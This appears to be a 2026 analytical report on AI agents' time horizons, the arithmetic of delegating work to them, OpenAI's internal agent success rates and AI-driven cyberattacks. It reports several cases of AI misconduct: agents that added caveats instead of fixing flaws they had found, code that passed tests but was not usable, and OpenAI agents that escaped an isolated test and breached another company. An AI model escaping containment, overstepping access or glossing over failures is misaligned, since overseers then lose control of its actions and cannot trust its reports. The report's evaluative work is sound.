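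METR's researchers examined part of this gap in their 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for "messiness", giving one point for each of 16 features that make real work harder, such as a resource that can run out, a need to coordinate in real time or an unfamiliar situation.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone predicted. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points.

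Nobody has published the same analysis for Mythos, and a linear trend can't hold over the whole scale. But the result suggests that METR's suite covers the less messy half of the range and that time horizons would be shorter in the messier half. The researchers found no sign that progress was slower on messier tasks, so messiness may delay a given ability without preventing it.

### Code that passes its tests

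Automatic scoring hides another weakness. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent on 18 real tasks from two large open-source code repositories. The original developers' tests allowed automatic scoring of each task. Reviewers also examined one randomly chosen run per task by hand to judge whether a maintainer could accept the agent's code without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of failure, including missing functionality and inadequate tests.

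The agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its submissions was ready to use as it stood. Even the code that worked had problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a submission that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole task would take. Using the agent would still save a useful amount of time, but much less than the test results suggest.

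According to a summary on daily.dev, METR later had four maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. The share they would have accepted averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failures of the core function.

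Maintainers sometimes reject good human work too, so METR had them review changes written by people and adjusted for how often they rejected those. After the adjustment, the agents' score was still only about half their benchmark score. METR found weaker evidence that the agents' work was improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the automatic ones.

One explanation is that AI companies train their models heavily on tasks a program can grade. In its note, METR points out that benchmark builders who use such tasks therefore have to make them more realistic than the companies' own to avoid overstating the models' abilities.

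The gap also appears outside code. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which people with experience in a field scored AI's work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning "minimally sufficient" without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on roughly 65% of tasks but still fell short when the standard or the stakes rose, so a manager who needs better than minimally sufficient work can't use the 65% figure.

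Research is even harder to grade. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers to investigate. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The team also spent over a hundred hours reading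 the agents' logs to understand what had gone wrong, and few companies could spend that long on each assignment.

### The arithmetic of delegation

Checking takes time, and a manager has to set that time against the work saved. If a person explains the task, checks the result and redoes the work after a failure, then:

expected human time = instruction + checking + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task oneself

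METR's fitted curve gives Mythos about a 65% chance of success on an 8-hour task. If writing the instructions takes half an hour, checking the result takes two hours, and a person redoes the task when Mythos fails, the expected human time is 0.5 + 2 + 0.35 × 8, or 5.3 hours. Delegating saves 2.7 hours on average. If checking takes five hours, the total is 8.3 hours, and doing the task oneself is quicker.

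The table shows the expected human time for other combinations, again with half an hour of instruction.

| Success rate on an 8-hour task | 1-hour check | 2-hour check | 5-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 hours | 6.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 65% | 4.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4.1 hours | 7.1 hours |

A model that succeeds half the time is worth using if someone can check its work in an hour, but one that succeeds 80% of the time saves less than an hour if checking takes five hours.

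A longer horizon helps less than one might expect. Suppose a new model has the same slope as Mythos but twice the horizon, 34 hours instead of 17. It would have about a 77% chance of success on an 8-hour task, and with a two-hour check, the expected time spent would fall from 5.3 hours to 4.4. Keeping Mythos and cutting the check to one hour would save slightly more.

The calculation favors the agent in several ways. For example, it assumes that a manager would accept all the work that METR counts as passing. If a manager would reject half of that work, as the maintainers did, the success rate would fall from 65% to about 33%. The expected time with a two-hour check would then be 7.9 hours, and delegating would save almost no time.

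The calculation also assumes that the employee would need the full eight hours, but METR's scale measures how long a newcomer would take. Someone who already knows the code might need only two hours. Delegating the task would then take 0.5 + 2 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.2 hours, which is longer than the two hours of work it avoids.

It also assumes that the check catches every failure. If the check missed one failure in ten, then at a 65% success rate, 3.5% of all assignments would end in an unnoticed mistake. Delegating would stop saving time once such a mistake took more than about 85 hours of work to fix. A bug in an internal dashboard would rarely take that long, but an error in a payroll system or a customer's medical records easily could.

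However, the formula counts a failed attempt as worthless. If the employee can repair it in a third of the time, as METR estimated for working but untidy code, delegation is worthwhile more often than the formula implies.

In METR's note, the author warns against assuming that doubling the time horizon doubles automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so people may spend longer helping it each time. To estimate time saved from a time horizon, the author says, researchers would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand.

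### OpenAI's records of its own work

OpenAI has published some of the best data on what happens when skilled people delegate their actual work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports the share of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

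The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and almost tripled for the longer ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which may explain part of the rise. They may have learned to avoid work that agents do badly, which would exaggerate the improvement. They may also have begun to delegate harder work, which would hide some of it.

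Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Three of the figures below come from OpenAI's summary. Those for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
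| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A manager at OpenAI would learn more from this table than from any single time horizon. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

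For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the first report in the series, an AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the work that is hardest to check. Between January and July, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

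The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of 4-to-8-hour tasks alone. Both can be true if the intern completes multi-day tasks only sometimes, or with help, but a company that read only the announcement would expect too much.

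### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam used these records to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do at work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimated from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the data imply to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools.

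Naam then compared these figures with the horizons that benchmarks predict. The predictions were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. Naam estimated these horizons, which METR didn't measure, using a rule of thumb that METR's 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The three hours that METR measured for Mythos is about 12 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's, although the companies were using newer models by the autumn.

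Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold, because it measures task length by how long newcomers take. A tenfold gap would account for most of the difference and leave a factor of three or four, which messy goals and stricter judging could plausibly explain.

The gap also looks smaller at a 50% success rate. If OpenAI's two bands represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's formula gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, roughly an eighth of the horizon METR measured for Mythos. The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which matches Naam's figure. The match could be luck, because the calculation uses only two data points, both from much longer tasks.

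For March, the same calculation gives about 50 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. This supports Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. It also suggests that his choice of 80% makes progress look slower than it was at other levels.

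METR and the companies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. METR gives every model the same self-contained tasks, so it can compare models fairly across years. OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate, wrote their own instructions, which were sometimes poor, and worked in a code base that the agents had to learn. A classifier then estimated how long the work would have taken a person. These data cover only one company, and its frontier AI research is probably harder to delegate than a retailer's routine programming. They are still a closer guide than METR's results for a manager deciding what to hand over next week.

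### Delegating at 50%

OpenAI's researchers delegated a great deal despite these success rates. By mid-August, agents in the research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday. By mid-October, according to iXBT, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. OpenAI's counts include helpers that an agent starts, so four agents may be working on fewer than four projects. Most of the hesitation that Fortune described in September seems to have faded within weeks.

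This can make sense because an agent with a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task saves 83 minutes on average before any overhead. If writing the instructions takes ten minutes, delegation saves time as long as checking the result takes less than 73 minutes. Even at the 25% success rate for serving code, the same task still leaves 35 minutes for checking. Researchers can often tell within that time whether a program runs, and they can discard the agent's changes if it doesn't.

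Software work is unusually easy to delegate because automatic tests can check it and changes can be undone, and agents are no longer new there. In its progress report for February 2026, METR said that many developers were using agents on several tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long any one task took. Work without automatic tests or a way to undo mistakes takes much more effort to check, even if agents succeed at the same rate.

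OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In another poll, reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These are opinions from people who build the product, but they suggest that an agent can be useful before it is reliable.

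The formula leaves out the price of the agents, which other companies would have to pay. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. That would buy 24 to 48 hours of human work at the rates METR paid its testers. Unlike OpenAI, a customer pays list price for the models, so it could save its employees' time and still lose money.

Heavy delegation doesn't guarantee that the whole organization moves faster either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that agents were automating some parts of AI research there, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration overall. OpenAI's September report suggests this may be because, as agents take over some tasks, the tasks hardest to automate fill more of the researchers' time and limit how fast the rest of the work can proceed.

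## Palo Alto Networks' warning about autonomous attackers

On 7 May 2026, the day before METR added Mythos to its chart, the American security company Palo Alto Networks warned that the newest AI models had turned from assistants into "autonomous" attackers. The Decoder covered both announcements in one article. The pairing was natural because finishing two days of software work and breaking into a network unaided both sound like AI working alone for long stretches.

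METR's hours describe how long tasks take people, not how long a model worked without help, and none of Palo Alto Networks' figures describes that either. The two organizations also used different versions of Mythos. Palo Alto Networks had the stronger April version because it was a Project Glasswing partner.

### What the company claimed

Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026) draws on early access to Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. It makes four main claims:

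- Three weeks of model-assisted analysis matched a full year of manual penetration testing, in which people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. The analysis also covered more of the code.
- The models could combine several minor flaws into one critical route into a system.
- With AI's help, an attacker could get from first entry to stealing data in as little as 25 minutes.
- Attackers would have similar tools "significantly" sooner than the company had predicted.

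The earlier prediction, in Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), was six months from 17 April. The May update of the *Defender's Guide* changed this to three to five months from 13 May. Both windows close in mid-October, so the revision moved only the earliest date, to mid-August.

The forecast was reasonable. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open models, which anyone can download, to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. With the same lag, an open model would match Mythos between August and early November. But AISI (2026) cautioned that the lag did not predict when open models would reach that level.

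### What the figures compare

Palo Alto Networks disclosed almost none of the information needed to judge its three-week figure. It did not say how many people did the year of manual testing, what it spent on the models, or whether "matched" refers to the number of flaws, their severity or the hours of work. In April it said that hundreds of its best engineers had been assessing the models. If 100 of them worked for three weeks, they put in 300 person-weeks, more than five testers would in a year. Compared with a manual team of five, the models would have saved calendar time but no labor. The company also didn't report what an older model would have found with the same people and software.

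The 25-minute figure comes from Palo Alto Networks' own simulation of a ransomware attack, not from Mythos. The company's *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) reported it a year earlier. Real intrusions are generally slower but can be nearly as fast. IT Brief New Zealand (2026) reports 72 minutes for the fastest intrusions handled by Unit 42, the company's research and incident-response arm, but according to the 2025 post, one in five cases in 2024 took under an hour. The 72 minutes therefore probably describes a group of fast cases rather than the single fastest one.

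The best evidence for the warning came six days later, when Palo Alto Networks published the results of scanning more than 130 of its own products. The models had helped it find 75 real flaws, none of which attackers were exploiting. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) compares this with the usual five to ten a month. The comparison exaggerates the models' contribution, because the first full scan of a large product range should find more flaws than an ordinary month's work. Still, a security company gains little from publicizing flaws in its own products, so this claim is more credible than the others.

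Palo Alto Networks stood to gain from the warning. In its 7 May statement, the company introduced a service called Frontier AI Defense, with partners including Accenture, Deloitte and IBM, and told readers that their time to prepare was running out. By August the service used Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Unit 42 Defends Organizations Against Next-Gen Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This commercial motive is a good reason to ask for the missing details, though it doesn't make the findings false.

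### From 50% to an "autonomous operator"

Palo Alto Networks' boldest claim in the statement is that the new models are roughly 50% better than their predecessors in "coding efficiency", and that this is the threshold at which AI becomes an autonomous operator. The company doesn't define coding efficiency or name a test. In April, it had used the same figure only to compare Mythos with Anthropic's previous best model. Three weeks later, it applied the figure to models from several companies, though those models are unlikely to have all improved by the same amount.

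Greater efficiency also doesn't imply greater independence. A programmer who finishes a three-hour job in two hours is 50% more efficient but may need just as much direction. The company's product chief, Lee Klarich, told Axios that finding the flaws had taken extensive human expertise and a great deal of time building software to guide the models. About 30% of the reported flaws were not real, so people had to sort through the reports. In internal tests, the models wrote working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) more than 70% of the time, but writing an exploit is only one step of an attack.

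A better argument for a threshold, which Palo Alto Networks didn't make, is that an attack is a chain of steps, so a modest improvement at each step can determine whether a model ever reaches the end. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos averaged 22 steps, or 38% more, and finished in three of ten attempts.

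So a gain of less than 50% turned a model that never finished into one that sometimes did. But the point at which that happens depends on the length and difficulty of the attack, so no single percentage applies to attacks in general.

### What a time horizon says about an attack

Cybersecurity tasks are only part of METR's suite, so the 16-hour figure does not measure hacking ability. Two other groups have applied the method to cybersecurity alone.

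The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, put the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 at roughly three hours, a quarter of METR's figure. Part of the difference may arise because Lyptus limited each task to two million tokens.

In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by contrast, Mythos passed all six tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The longest task was 12 hours, so AISI had reached the limit of its tasks in the same month as METR. In February, AISI had estimated that horizons on its cyber tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. It could not tell whether Mythos and GPT-5.5 were a one-time jump above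 that trend or the start of a faster one.

METR's fitted curve predicts that the early version of Mythos would succeed at the 20-hour simulated attack about 47% of the time. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, these results agree fairly well with a curve based mostly on other kinds of work.

A 50% success rate also means something different to an attacker. An employer usually wants one particular job done and has to pay someone to check it. An attacker can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, and can try again if it hasn't. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be:

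1 − (1 − success rate)^n

Attempts at the same task are far from independent. If they were independent, a model with a 50% success rate would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But GPT-5 always passed some tasks, always failed others and sometimes passed the rest. With that split, five tries would raise the overall success rate only from 50% to about 66%, assuming even odds on the tasks it sometimes passed.

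Changing targets helps an attacker more than repeating the same attack. If a criminal doesn't care which company pays the ransom and has a 10% chance of breaking into each of 20 unrelated companies, the chance of getting into at least one is 88%. Tasks far longer than a model's 50% horizon can therefore matter in cybersecurity, even though no employer would delegate them to the model.

Live defenders, however, make attacks harder. A failed attempt can set off an alarm, and the defenders may then close the route and watch for the next attempt. METR's tasks have no live defenders. AISI's simulated networks in April and May had none either, and did not penalize triggering alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to.

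### More flaws, and more that attackers use

That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and supported part of the warning. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Mythos's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Epoch cited Palo Alto Networks' report of doing a year's worth of testing in three weeks, but noted that companies had also begun spending much more on looking for flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

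The number of published flaws then rose sharply. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another count was 97,664, more than double the 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, although it credits Anthropic with only about 0.5% of the total.

Attackers exploit few of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's Garrity (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published. Among flaws that AI had helped find, the share was 1.3% (14 of 1,061). He concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence so far, but warned that attacks often come to light long after a flaw is published.

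Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that the share of flaws that were exploited was still about 1.4% in November. Because the total was much larger, the same share meant many more exploited flaws. VulnCheck had added 1,363 to its list by then, whereas Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* (2026) gives 884 for all of 2025. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers, who use a narrower definition, also found an increase.

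| Count | All of 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Published flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Exploited flaws added to VulnCheck's list | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period (Google) | 127 | 141 by the end of August |

Most of VulnCheck's increase came after Garrity's report. The list grew by about 80 flaws a month in the first half of the year and by more than 190 a month afterward. Some of the faster growth could reflect better detection or older flaws that VulnCheck added late. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported that the US government's list showed no rise and quoted a Trend Micro researcher who saw no numbers to support the "doom and gloom prophets", but that view was harder to defend by November.

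The 1.4% figure is a poor test of the warning because it counts flaws rather than attacks, and one flaw can let criminals into thousands of companies. It also falls whenever defenders publish flaws that nobody was going to use, and they published many of these. Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to Chrome.

The speed of exploitation is a better sign that attackers have changed how they work. The median time between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn published flaws into working attacks than to discover new ones. That makes slow repairs more dangerous, and by 2 November software maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic (2026) had reported to them.

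### Attacks carried out by AI agents

None of these counts shows whether an AI carried out an attack by itself. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a real case that came close. A criminal used AI agents to break into a company's network as part of a ransomware attack. In less than ten hours, the agents did what Unit 42 estimates would take several teams of people about two weeks, and they didn't need any previously unknown flaw. The criminal set the goals and made the important decisions, and one of the company's existing controls blocked part of the attack. The claim that the agents ran on leading AI models comes partly from the attacker, and Unit 42 ends its account by recommending its own service. The case is still much stronger evidence than an unexplained 50% figure.

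In a second case, which involved no criminal, OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped from an isolated security test and breached Hugging Face, another AI company. Business Standard reports that this took hours and would probably have taken people weeks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) lists more recent attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but calls them only "AI-assisted", which could mean anything from using AI to write an email to having it carry out the complete operation.

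On 1 December, AISI published its hardest test yet, in which models were given only a goal and had to attack a well-protected company network where no way in had been left on purpose. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an attacker with similar access could afford many attempts. The models also devised new techniques, whereas in May Palo Alto Networks had reassured its customers that AI was finding new attacks but not new attack techniques.

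The test still favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.
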